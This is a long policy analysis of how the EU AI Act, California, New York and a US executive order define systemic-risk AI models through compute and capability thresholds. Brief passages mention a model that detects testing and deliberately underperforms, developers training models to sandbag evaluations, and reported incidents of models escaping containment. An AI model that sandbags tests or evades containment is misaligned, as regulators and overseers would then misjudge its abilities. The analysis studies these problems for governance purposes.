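| | Ordinary model fails in most hospitals at once | Very capable model has a hundred users | Public trust slowly erodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | Yes, by analogy | No | Not on its own |
| Digital Services Act | No | No | Yes, if a very large platform contributes |
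| AI Act, read for ability | No | Yes | Only if advanced abilities drive it |
| AI Act, read for reach | Yes | No | Yes, if the model is widely used |
| California and New York | No | Yes, for the listed harms | No |

In the first case, most European hospitals use the same ordinary model to check drug doses, and a faulty update makes it approve dangerous doses at all of them on the same morning. This closely resembles a banking crisis in which every bank holds the same bad asset. Yet under the ability reading it isn't a systemic risk, because the danger isn't specific to advanced capabilities.

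The reach reading handles this case better, but even the 10,000-user presumption could miss this model. If the hospitals buy their software from one supplier, the model's provider may have only one registered business user. The Act's rules for high-risk systems would probably apply to the dose checker as a medical product, once the postponed rules take effect. They would require the supplier to manage the product's risks, but not to assess whether a whole health system should depend on one model. California's law wouldn't apply even if the model were a frontier model and hundreds of patients died, because an honest mistake is not among the three kinds of conduct it lists.

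In the second case, a company gives a hundred researchers access to a model that is better than any other at designing new pathogens. The number of users doesn't matter under California and New York law. Their definition of catastrophic risk covers a model's "development, storage, use, or deployment", so in principle an unused model that someone could steal from a server also poses such a risk.

The same result is harder to reach under the AI Act. The model's ability is at the frontier and the foreseeable harm is enormous, but with a hundred users there is hardly a value chain for the risk to spread through. The best answer is that the definition requires only that the risk "can" spread, and a company can open a model to millions of people in a day. The Code also treats the potential for a few people to cause disproportionate harm as a sign of systemic risk.

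In the third case, AI-written text and images gradually make people doubt everything they read, over ten years and with no single culprit. The DSA's reference to civic discourse fits this well, at least for the platforms on which the material spreads. The AI Act mentions society as a whole, and Recital 110 refers to democratic processes and false content. But cheap, old models can also flood the internet with false text, so it's hard to show that the risk is specific to the most advanced ones. The Code's description of harmful manipulation doesn't quite fit either, because it refers to a "strategic distortion" aimed at particular people or populations, and nobody in this case is following a strategy. A provider could still list the erosion of trust as a risk to society.

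The state definitions deliberately exclude this case, which involves no single incident. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that SB 53 focuses on catastrophe rather than on more immediate risks such as bias and misinformation.

### Is the definition too vague?

Carey argues in the *European Journal of Risk Regulation* that the AI Act's notion of systemic risk creates more uncertainty than it removes. Carey accepts that general-purpose AI needs regulation but objects to basing that regulation on systemic risk. One objection is that the definition of high-impact capabilities is recursive, because it measures advanced models against advanced models and so doesn't indicate which harms the legislators wanted to prevent.

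"Comparative" would be a fairer word than "recursive", because a regulator can rank models by their test results without first deciding which are dangerous. But the ranking doesn't identify which harms to look for. Defenders of such open wording usually argue that a fixed list would soon be out of date. Carey's own example from another field supports them, because it shows that a precise rule based on immature science can be wrong. EU fishing rules set the mesh size of nets so that small fish could escape, and scientists later questioned whether catching the larger fish was any better for the stock.

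Carey also objects that the Act leaves the meaning of systemic risk to a voluntary code, which the regulated companies helped to write, and then to those companies' own assessments. Carey predicts a bias towards risks that engineers can measure, and cites as evidence the Code's third draft, which moved fundamental rights to a list of risks for "potential consideration".

The final Code partly addresses this. Independent experts led the drafting, with contributions from civil society as well as companies, and signatories must now consider fundamental rights when they list candidate risks. But the prediction was largely right, because all four specified risks can be assessed by testing what a model can do, and the company itself decides whether a risk to fundamental rights is systemic.

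Another criticism is that the systemic-risk duties apply only to the provider of a model, although harm usually happens through a finished product, or system, built on it. A product built on a top-tier model has few obligations beyond transparency unless its use is high-risk. Under the Code, providers should consider, as far as they can foresee, the software around their models and the computing power available to users. This helps with predictable products but much less with unexpected ones. Carey concedes that the obvious remedy, heavier duties for the companies that build the products, could overwhelm small firms.

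Researchers' lists of systemic risks differ greatly from the Code's. Carey cites a 2024 taxonomy by Risto Uuk and colleagues that has thirteen categories of systemic risk and fifty contributing factors. In the survey for *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), 76 experts judged how well 27 safety measures would reduce four systemic risks, including harmful bias and discrimination. *Governing General Purpose AI*, a policy brief from the German think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, separates systemic risks from unreliability and misuse. Weapons and hacking, which are central to the Code, would mostly be misuse under that scheme.

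A longer list isn't necessarily better, because a provider that must treat thirteen kinds of risk as equally urgent may study all of them superficially. Some of these risks, such as discrimination, are also covered by their own laws. The Code also had to follow Article 3(65), which doesn't bind academic taxonomies. Bias is the hardest omission to defend, because Recital 110 expressly names it among the risks that need attention. The Code mentions it only as a possible source of risk and, under the heading of non-discrimination, as a risk that a provider might add to its list. A provider whose new model is no more biased than older and weaker ones can argue that the problem isn't specific to high-impact capabilities, and leave it out.

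## Compute thresholds and how they are counted

Deciding whether a model poses systemic risk takes expert judgement about its abilities, reach and potential harm, and no regulator could make that judgement for every model. Lawmakers in the EU, California, New York and South Korea therefore start from the amount of computation used to train the model. The EU's threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP, and the other three use 10²⁶. At the rental price used above for Llama 3.1, reaching the EU's threshold costs a developer about $16 million in chip time, and reaching the higher one about $160 million.

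### Why lawmakers chose compute

The main advantage of using training compute as a threshold is that a developer can work it out before training the model, because such a large run requires a lot of planning and a large block of reserved chips. The developer can't know how good the model will be at hacking until it has trained and tested it.

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives the other usual reasons for regulating compute. Compute is detectable, because large training runs need buildings full of chips and a lot of electricity. Governments can keep it from people by restricting exports of advanced chips. It can also be quantified, while the quality of a data set or an algorithm mostly can't.

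Very large training runs are easier to detect than runs near the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites reliably find data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but might miss smaller ones. An H100 has a peak speed of about 989 trillion operations per second. If a developer gets half of that in practice, 10,000 chips would reach the EU's threshold in 23 days. A thousand chips, in a building that satellites might miss, would reach it in less than eight months but would need more than six years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP.

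The laws rely on companies' own figures. Ansari points out that no government has set up an independent technical way to check those figures.

The remaining reason is that models trained with more compute tend to be more capable. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the computing power behind AI models, uses this relationship to estimate a model's training compute from its test scores when the developer publishes too little about it. On models whose compute Epoch already knew, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so they can't reliably show whether a model near a threshold is above or below it. The Chinese model Qwen2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, but the estimate from its scores was 1.5 × 10²⁵, which would wrongly put it above the EU's threshold.

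### Presumption, filter or hard trigger

A compute threshold can legally serve as a presumption, a filter or a hard trigger. Under a presumption, a model above the threshold is treated as top-tier unless the developer shows otherwise. Under a filter, crossing the threshold only leads to a closer look, and any heavier duties depend on what the regulator finds. A hard trigger imposes those duties based on compute alone.

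Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a model belongs in the top tier if it has high-impact capabilities, and it is presumed to have them if its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. California and New York use hard triggers, so a developer above their thresholds can't avoid frontier status by arguing that its model is mediocre or harmless. South Korea's statute, as written, also uses a hard trigger. The revoked US Executive Order 14110 came closest to using compute as a filter, since developers above its threshold had to report their safety tests to the government but did not need permission to release a model.

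| | Mediocre model above the line | Dangerous model below the line |
|---|---|---|
| Presumption | In the top tier until the developer rebuts the presumption | Can still be in the top tier because of its abilities |
| Filter | The regulator looks at it and moves on | Missed, unless something else draws attention to it |
| Hard trigger | Full duties | No duties |

A hard trigger is easy to apply and leaves little to dispute, but any weakness in the threshold is also a weakness in the law. On paper, the EU's presumption allows for errors in both directions, but in practice it leaves a gap for models below the line. The guidelines of the European Commission (2025) require notification only for models that cross the compute line and for large modifications of models already in the top tier. If a smaller model matches the best ones, its developer has top-tier duties from that moment but no duty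 to tell the Commission, which would have to identify the model on its own.

### Notification and rebuttal in the EU

A provider must notify the Commission "without delay", and within two weeks, once its model meets the threshold or the provider knows that it will. Providers normally know before the model meets the threshold, because the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before the main pre-training run starts. A company that plans a run above the threshold therefore has to notify long before it has a model to sell. If the estimate is below the threshold, the provider still has to track the model's compute, even after release, because later training of the same model adds to the total. In the notification, the provider gives its estimate to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10²⁵, and explains how it arrived at the figure.

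The provider can also argue in its notification that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The most promising argument is that the model isn't among the most advanced, since systemic risks are by definition specific to high-impact capabilities. The provider has the burden of proof and should submit test results, or forecasts if training isn't finished. The European Commission also strongly advises it to include details such as the model's architecture, training data and expected use of tools. The Commission then decides whether the arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question. It also considers how far the model exceeds the threshold, so a provider has a better chance with a model at 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP than with one at 8 × 10²⁵.

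The Commission won't exempt a powerful model from the top tier's duties because its provider argues that it has been made safe. It treats safeguards as a way of meeting those duties. This seems right, because a safeguard can fail, and the duty to keep assessing the model is how anyone would find out.

Submitting arguments doesn't suspend the duties. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when it informs the provider. If it plans to reject them, the provider sees a draft decision and can respond. Even after accepting the arguments, the Commission can still designate the model on other grounds, and the provider has to notify it again if the facts change substantially.

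### A worked count

Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens. Parameters are active if they take part in processing a given token. Many recent models divide their weights into groups and use only a few groups at a time, so this one might have 600 billion weights in total. Only the active ones enter the formula:

6 × 100 billion × 15 trillion = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

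This is 10% below the EU's threshold, but the developer has other computation to count. An earlier model of the same size wrote 6 trillion tokens of practice material, and the developer kept the best tenth as part of the 15 trillion. Writing a token takes about two operations per active parameter, so this synthetic data cost 2 × 100 billion × 6 trillion = 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The nine-tenths that the developer threw away count too, because it had to generate everything in order to pick the best. After pre-training comes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, software grades the attempts, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. Assume that it costs another 0.8 × 10²⁴. The total is now

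9 × 10²⁴ + 1.2 × 10²⁴ + 0.8 × 10²⁴ = 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP,

and the model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities.

The result depends on choices unrelated to risk. Compute used to generate synthetic data doesn't count if the data are publicly accessible. Under a literal reading of the guidelines, this developer could publish its 6 trillion tokens and report 9.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the same model, just below the threshold.

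The guidelines also accept an error of up to 30% of the reported figure, so a developer that reports just under 10²⁵ is within the margin even if the true figure is almost 1.3 × 10²⁵. The developer can't choose the most convenient figure in the range, because the estimate has to reflect its best judgement and it has to document its assumptions. But the Commission would have a hard time proving bad faith in a close case.

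A provider can also start from its hardware. The formula is then

training compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed × share of peak speed achieved.

Most of the difficulty with the hardware method comes from the last factor, the share of peak performance that the chips achieve. At the 50% share the Commission assumes in its own examples, Meta's 31 million chip-hours for Llama 3.1 405B come to about 5.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, while the formula based on weights and tokens gives 3.8 × 10²⁵. The two estimates agree only if Meta's chips ran at about 34% of their peak, so a provider that uses the hardware method needs to have measured its own share. Every operation counts equally, including the lower-precision arithmetic that newer chips do faster and more cheaply.

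### What the Commission counts

As a general rule, the European Commission wants providers to count all compute that contributed or will contribute to a model's capabilities. Its examples of what to include and exclude, which it may change as the technology develops, are as follows.

| Counted | Not counted |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Tests of the finished model, including attempts to make it misbehave |
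| Generating private synthetic data, including what the developer discards | Generating synthetic data that are publicly accessible |
| Training of existing weights that the developer builds into the model | Training of a teacher model used for distillation |
| | Training of auxiliary models, such as those that score answers during reinforcement learning |
| | Research that improves the model only through what people learn from it |

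Some of the exclusions are practical. A developer that collects text from the internet can't tell which pages a chatbot wrote, let alone how much compute that took. Counting the compute used for tests could also discourage testing, since a developer could push its model over the threshold by testing it thoroughly.

The list answers most of the counting questions that Ball and Ramakrishnan raised as objections to compute thresholds, but only for the EU. Under California's SB 53, the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The law doesn't mention synthetic data. If every figure in the example above were ten times larger, the EU's method would give 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations. In California, the developer could argue that the total was 9.8 × 10²⁵ and that it therefore hadn't trained a frontier model.

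### More models above the line and more ability below it

A fixed compute threshold becomes less meaningful as the technology improves. Developers use more compute, so more models exceed the threshold. They also find more efficient methods, so models below it can gain abilities that once required more compute.

Epoch AI identified 33 publicly disclosed models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP, and another 22 that are probably below that threshold but that it couldn't rule out. It counts a model and its fine-tuned variants as one model. The list runs to mid-2025, so the current number is higher. Epoch rates only 9 of the 33 compute estimates as high-precision; it rates 14 as low-precision and 10 as speculative.

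The 33 models came from only 12 developers, among them Huawei, Mistral and the Saudi oil company Aramco. This is consistent with the Code of Practice drafters' assumption of 5 to 15 top-tier providers. A company can use much of the same risk process for all its models, so counting models overstates the difficulty of the regulator's task.

However, the number of models above the thresholds is projected to grow quickly. The median projection in Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) assumes that the compute of the largest training run continues to grow by a factor of 4.6 a year, or about tenfold every 18 months. The first model in Epoch's data above 10²⁶ FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025 with an estimated 4.6 × 10²⁶. Epoch projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027, with 10 in a conservative scenario and 80 in an aggressive one, and more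 than 200 by 2030. These figures include only notable models, for example those notable for their performance, cost or number of users. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a forecast published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, estimates that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU's lower threshold by the end of 2028.

Gains in efficiency are harder to measure. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language modelling had halved about every eight months since 2012. If that rate applied to a dangerous ability that first appeared in a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, developers could reproduce it after about 27 months with 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU's threshold, and after that with less.

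The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, had already shown how large the effect can be. It has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which works out to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the EU's threshold. In DeepSeek's own tests, it performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was seven months older. Epoch estimates that GPT-4o took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, more than ten times as much. Epoch derived that estimate from GPT-4o's test scores, and it could easily be off by a factor of two, but even half that amount would be well above the threshold.

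Raising a compute threshold would limit the growing number of models it covers, but it would also miss more of the dangerous models that need less compute. Epoch gives a numerical estimate for 25 of its 33 models, and only two, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, exceed 10²⁶ FLOP. Raising the EU's threshold to that level would have removed the presumption for the other 23. This would suit the AI Act's comparative definition of high-impact capabilities, but not a government worried about a particular ability, such as expert help with a pathogen. That ability is just as dangerous when it takes a tenth of the compute, so the government would have to lower its threshold over time, and the threshold would soon cover hundreds of models, many of them from small firms.

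A falling threshold would also be harder to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten examined what happens to proposed international agreements on AI chips as dangerous abilities need less compute. Inspectors could still monitor chips in known facilities and track new chips from the factory. Finding hidden facilities would become impossible first, because a small data centre looks much like any other building.

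### Ways around the line

A developer can also deliberately stay below a threshold. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari cites four techniques that Matteo Pistillo and Pablo Villalobos identified: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and using more compute when the model answers questions.

The EU's counting method handles reuse and expansion fairly well. If a developer enlarges a model that took 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and uses another 4 × 10²⁴ to train the larger version, it has to report a total of 1.2 × 10²⁵. Fine-tuning another company's model falls under the separate one-third rule, whose threshold few modifications reach.

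Distillation creates a much larger gap. Suppose a developer trains a student model with 20 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, which takes 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A teacher with 500 billion active parameters then writes 100 billion tokens of worked answers, which takes about 10²³ FLOP. Training the student on those answers adds only about 10²² FLOP. The total is roughly 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 13% of the EU's threshold, and it would be the same even if the teacher had taken 10²⁷ FLOP to train. The student will usually be weaker than the teacher, but it may be stronger than anything its developer could have trained from scratch with the same compute.

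There is a reasonable case for leaving the teacher model's training compute out of the student's total. If it counted, a start-up that trained a model on a few thousand answers from a leading chatbot would have to add all of the chatbot's compute to its own, which would put its model in the top tier. Counting only part of the teacher's compute would require measuring how much the student had learned from the teacher, and it would be simpler to test the student.

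The last technique is to use more inference-time compute, the compute a model uses while it answers, which doesn't add to its training compute. A model with 100 billion active parameters needs about 10¹⁴ FLOP to write a short answer of 500 tokens. If it instead makes 100 attempts at a problem, reasons for 20,000 tokens in each and picks the best, it needs 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, or 4,000 times as much. That can turn a problem it usually gets wrong into one it usually gets right, especially when it can check the answers, as with computer code. Ansari gives the illustration of a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in a single pass, but only 10²⁴ in one that uses more compute to answer.

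Epoch AI thinks that OpenAI's small reasoning models o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini are probably all below 10²⁵ FLOP. It also reported on its *Data Insights* page in November 2026 that capacity for agentic inference had grown 4.6 times in a year, compared with 2.6 times for computing capacity.

Two things limit the loophole that inference-time compute creates. First, someone has to pay for it on every use, so it helps an attacker with one hard problem more than it helps a thousand casual users. Second, the reinforcement learning that teaches a model to reason at length counts as training, and developers have been spending more on it. The EU's presumption does not count inference compute, but its underlying test is whether a model has high-impact capabilities, and the Commission could take into account what the model can do with more time to think. California's trigger has no similar capability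 test.

### A first filter or a poor proxy

Two papers from 2024 set out the main positions. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended training compute as an initial filter. They considered it the best available way to pick out potentially dangerous models because a regulator can apply it cheaply and early, but thought that the safety measures a developer has to take should depend on tests of the model's abilities instead. Sara Hooker argued that thresholds as governments had written them were shortsighted and would probably fail to reduce risk. Hooker considered the relationship between compute and risk too uncertain and too quick to change, partly because developers keep finding ways to improve models without more training compute.

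The disagreement depends largely on which errors matter. If crossing the line leads only to a few tests, wrongly selecting a harmless model does little harm, and a crude filter is good enough. But a filter does nothing about a dangerous model it misses. DeepSeek-V3 and the small reasoning models are evidence for Hooker's view on this point, because they show that strong models can fall below the line. They don't supply a better first test, though, and a regulator that wanted to test abilities directly would still need some way to decide which of the many thousands of published models to test first.

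In 2025 and 2026, researchers mostly supported keeping the compute threshold and debated what to add to it. Ansari reports that Pistillo and colleagues want to combine it with capability tests and post-release monitoring. Ansari similarly sees it as a useful first screen that can't govern what happens after a model is trained. Erben and colleagues defend the EU's approach in the most detail. According to Ansari, they recommend raising the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP and reviewing it periodically.

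The Commission has not taken up that recommendation. The AI Act requires it to amend the threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, which leaves the timing largely to the Commission. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April 2026, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that experts and EU governments had urged an update but the Commission hadn't committed to one. The Digital Omnibus didn't change the threshold either. Article 51 still sets it at 10²⁵ in the version consolidated on 27 July 2026, which the Commission's AI Act Service Desk reproduces. There is no sign of a change since.

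Until the Commission amends its threshold, companies whose models have fallen behind the frontier have to seek exemptions one at a time through the rebuttal procedure. This requires some paperwork, but it also gives the Commission information about models it would otherwise not hear of. An amendment would take time, because the European Parliament and the member states' governments have at least three months to object. South Korea's government can change its threshold by decree. California needs a new statute, although SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definition every year, starting by January 2027.

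## Capability thresholds and official designation

A capability threshold attaches a legal status or duty to a level of measured ability. It can therefore directly cover a small model that proves very good at hacking, a case that adjusting a compute threshold does little to address. Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas law school, makes the general case in The Regulatory Review's *Focusing AI Governance on Qualitative Capability Leaps*. He wants lawmakers to concentrate on abilities that were previously impossible or available only to a few well-resourced groups, such as designing pathogens, and to leave "boring AI" like scheduling tools to existing law. Frazier accepts that reasonable people may disagree about some cases. For example, software that infers an illness from someone's shopping could be a new kind of threat to privacy or a worse version of an old one.

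The EU and the US government both use capability as a test. The EU compares a model with the most advanced models, while the US order of June 2026 covers only hacking ability, which an intelligence agency measures.

### Designation by the European Commission

The provider of a model trained with little compute may not realize that it matches the most capable models, or may choose not to disclose this. The European Commission can still designate the model as one with systemic risk. Its *General FAQ* describes designation as a way to cover models that may pose systemic risks but fall below the compute threshold. According to its *Article 52* page, the Commission can also designate a model with systemic risk if it learns of one that nobody has notified it about.

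The Commission must consider the seven criteria in Annex XIII, some of which are flexible. For example, it can infer training compute from a combination of estimated cost, training time and energy use, according to Prighter's *Annex XIII* page. On the figures above, 10,000 H100 chips drawing 10 megawatts reach 10²⁵ FLOP in 23 days, using about 5.6 gigawatt-hours. A developer that publishes its electricity use therefore reveals roughly how much compute it used.

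The criterion on test results includes how many tasks a model can do without extra training, how well it learns new ones, how autonomously it works and which tools it can use. Another criterion concerns types of input and output, with biological sequences as an example. This seems relevant to models such as Evo 2, but the Commission could designate a specialist biology model only if it met the definition of a general-purpose model.

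The Annex doesn't assign weights to its criteria. Recital 111, on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk site, calls for an overall assessment, so a provider can't work out in advance whether its model qualifies the way it can with the compute threshold. The Commission could make the test more predictable by adding benchmarks and indicators, which Article 51, on the same site, requires it to do when necessary to keep up with the technology.

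After a designation, the provider must wait at least six months before asking the Commission to reassess the model, and the request must give new and detailed reasons. If the Commission upholds the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again. The most likely new reason is that better models have come out, which can easily happen in less than six months.

### Alerts from the scientific panel

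The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the AI Act's scientific panel. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page lists 60 independent experts, who serve renewable two-year terms. Most work in universities. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio is a member.

According to the European Commission's *Article 90* page, the panel can issue an alert when it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model either poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level or meets the conditions for the top tier. The alert must give a contact at the provider, describe the facts and explain the panel's reasons. Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025) adds that at least a simple majority of the panel's members must agree. With 60 members, that takes 31 votes, so a few specialists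 who see a danger in their own field have to persuade many colleagues from other fields. An alert allows the AI Office to investigate after informing the board of member-state representatives, but it doesn't oblige the Commission to designate the model.

The Commission appointed the panel in June 2026, ten months after the rules for general-purpose models began to apply. By late November, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, members had contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic for information about recent incidents in which models escaped containment. Neither that account nor the Commission's page on the panel mentions an alert or a designated model, but this doesn't prove that there have been none. The Act requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting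 trade secrets.

### A single score for general ability

*A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) proposes a way for the Commission to measure the high-impact capabilities referred to in Article 51. The three wrote it as outside experts for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, and it doesn't represent the Commission's position. Hobbhahn has since joined the scientific panel.

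They propose six public benchmarks, or standard tests:

- **MMLU-Pro**: multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects, with ten options each.
- **GPQA-diamond**: science questions that can take a human expert more than half an hour.
- **MATH-level-5**: the hardest of five levels in a collection of mathematics problems.
- **HumanEval**: short programming exercises.
- **SWE-Bench-verified**: repairs to real software, cut from 500 tasks to 50 to save money.
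- **MLE-Bench-lite**: machine-learning engineering projects.

To combine the results, they use principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted sum of scores on which models differ most. They rescale the benchmarks first, so that one with a wide spread of scores doesn't dominate. Models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others, so they treat this sum as a measure of general ability. They tried this out with the first four benchmarks. To get a model's score, they multiply each result, a fraction between 0 and 1, by the benchmark's weight, add up the products and subtract 5.25. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, the products are:

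| Benchmark | Weight | GPT-4o's result | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 2.60 | 0.735 | 1.91 |
| GPQA-diamond | 3.27 | 0.439 | 1.44 |
| MATH-level-5 | 2.30 | 0.476 | 1.09 |
| HumanEval | 1.98 | 0.902 | 1.79 |

They add up to 6.23, so GPT-4o's score is about 0.98, or 0.99 before rounding the weights.

The formula ranks models, but the regulator sets the threshold for the top tier by picking a reference model and using its score. Hobbhahn and colleagues chose GPT-4o only as an illustration, and thought that OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 would have been more realistic by July 2025.

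Eight of the 33 models in their sample scored above GPT-4o. The two tests sort models differently, as some of the scores show when compared with the training compute figures given earlier.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Above the EU's compute threshold? | Score | Reaches GPT-4o's 0.99? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | Probably under 10²⁵ | Probably not | 3.11 | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | No | 1.83 | Yes |
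| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | No | 1.11 | Yes |
| GPT-4o | About 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes | 0.99 | Reference model |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes | 0.52 | No |

The sample was only a demonstration, and some of its results are plainly wrong. It lists Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, at 73% on the hardest mathematics problems and GPT-4o at 48%. Hobbhahn and colleagues filled a few gaps in the data with statistical estimates, which may explain the error.

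They also tested how stable the ranking is. Adding random errors of about five percentage points to the results changed the order of roughly 23 of the 528 possible pairs of models. That is a small share, but a change in order near a legal threshold could affect which models it covers. Mistral Large scored 0.94, just below GPT-4o, and about three more correct answers on GPQA-diamond's 198 questions would have closed the gap.

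The method would take little work to apply, because most developers already run MMLU-Pro and a model that scored under 65% on it would need no further tests. A simple average would be even easier to explain, and it ranks the same eight models above GPT-4o.

A general score fits the EU's definition of high-impact capabilities, which is based on comparing models with each other, but it is much less informative about particular dangers. Hobbhahn and colleagues warn that coding tests wouldn't help assess biological abilities, and they leave open whether their method is suitable for deciding which models pose systemic risk.

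### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

The US order takes the opposite approach and measures one dangerous ability. Its text in the Federal Register gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days, until 1 August 2026, to set up the following process with other agencies:

1. The agencies develop a classified benchmark for advanced hacking ability and a threshold above which a model is a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes the determination, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, CISA's director and others.
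2. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development meets the threshold.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners". Conditions on confidentiality, security and intellectual property protect the developer.
4. The developer and the government together select the trusted partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

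The 30 days are counted back from the release to trusted partners, which may be well before the public release. If a developer planned to give its model to a group of banks on 1 March and to everyone else on 1 May, government access could begin on 30 January. The banks would then have two months to find and fix weaknesses in their systems before criminals could use the same model. For the same purpose, the order sets up a clearinghouse through which the government, AI companies and infrastructure operators coordinate how they search for software flaws and distribute patches.

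The process is voluntary. The section doesn't authorize any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing a model. A developer can therefore skip the process, or go through it and release the model whatever the NSA finds. This limit applies only to what officials can do under the section, so it wouldn't stop Congress from requiring a licence. The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a developer couldn't use it to challenge a determination.

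The framework that puts this into practice was still unpublished in early September. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that the administration had finished it on 1 August and previewed it to selected technology companies, largely excluding smaller and open-source developers. More than 25 organizations from the left and right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, asked the White House to publish it. They argued that keeping the framework secret entrenches the biggest laboratories while everyone else works without knowing what it contains. The order doesn't specify what happens if the government finds a serious problem during its 30 days, or what a company must do to qualify as a trusted partner.

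### What capability tests miss

A test shows what a model did under certain conditions, but the model may be able to do much more with better instructions, better tools or more time. In the trial by Hobbhahn and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 came third from last, behind much weaker models, because it kept running out of tokens before answering. They recognized the mistake because R1 was already famous, but a regulator testing an unknown model might have believed the result.

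For tests in which a model acts as an agent, they recommend a basic set of tools: a command line, a Python interpreter and a file editor. They don't try to get the best possible performance, because they only need to compare models. This is reasonable for the EU's relative standard if every model gets equally good conditions. It would be a bad way to judge whether a model can break into a power company, since an attacker will keep looking for better methods.

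Much also depends on developers' own judgements, such as which results are conclusive and when to stop testing. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) points out that providers don't have to disclose these as decisions, and proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them. The taxonomy would help the AI Office compare companies, though it wouldn't reveal a capability that all of them had missed.

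Developers may also want a low score. They could train a model to do badly on a particular test, or test it half-heartedly. Hobbhahn and colleagues would forbid training on the test questions, rely on statistical checks and whistleblowers to catch cheating, and use the regulator's result if it is much higher. They also expect companies to avoid low scores because these would make the model less attractive to customers. That makes sense for mathematics and coding, but few customers will care whether a chatbot is good at designing pathogens. A model that can detect when it is being tested might also underperform without its developer's knowledge. None of the penalties for developers would prevent this.

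Benchmarks also become saturated as models approach the maximum score. A perfect result on all four tests in the trial would give a score of 4.90, which no later model could exceed, however capable. Hobbhahn and colleagues would drop a benchmark once the three best models were within one percentage point of its maximum, and in 2025 they already suspected that HumanEval had become too easy. They recommend revising the tests and the threshold every six months. A provider could then train a model under one standard and release it under another. Saturation matters less when the threshold is a fixed level of danger, because a hacking test, for example, only has to separate models above that level from those below it.

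Timing is the hardest weakness to fix, because by the time a developer can test a model's abilities, thieves can steal the weights and the developer may already be using the model internally. The US order reduces the delay by letting developers submit unfinished models. In the EU, the Commission could designate a model months after its release, by which time thousands of people may have downloaded it.

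### Secrecy and independent assessors

A developer can put its own results into a public formula and plan accordingly, but with a classified benchmark it has to submit the model to find out whether it crosses the threshold. Even then, the government shares its assessments only "as appropriate". A start-up therefore can't tell investors whether to expect an extra month before release, and it can't design a model to stay below the threshold. This uncertainty is tolerable while participation is voluntary, but it would be much harder to justify if the government made the review compulsory.

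There are good reasons for some secrecy, however. Published questions tend to end up in training data, after which a high score may reflect memory more than skill. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest hidden tests for this reason, and to catch developers who manipulate their results. Publishing a realistic hacking test may also expose unfixed software flaws or the NSA's own methods. If the exact threshold were public, developers could aim to score just below it.

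These arguments are much better reasons for hiding the tasks than for hiding the whole standard. Examination boards keep their questions secret but publish the syllabus. The NSA could similarly announce that it looks for models that can break into a well-defended company network without human help, while keeping the test networks classified.

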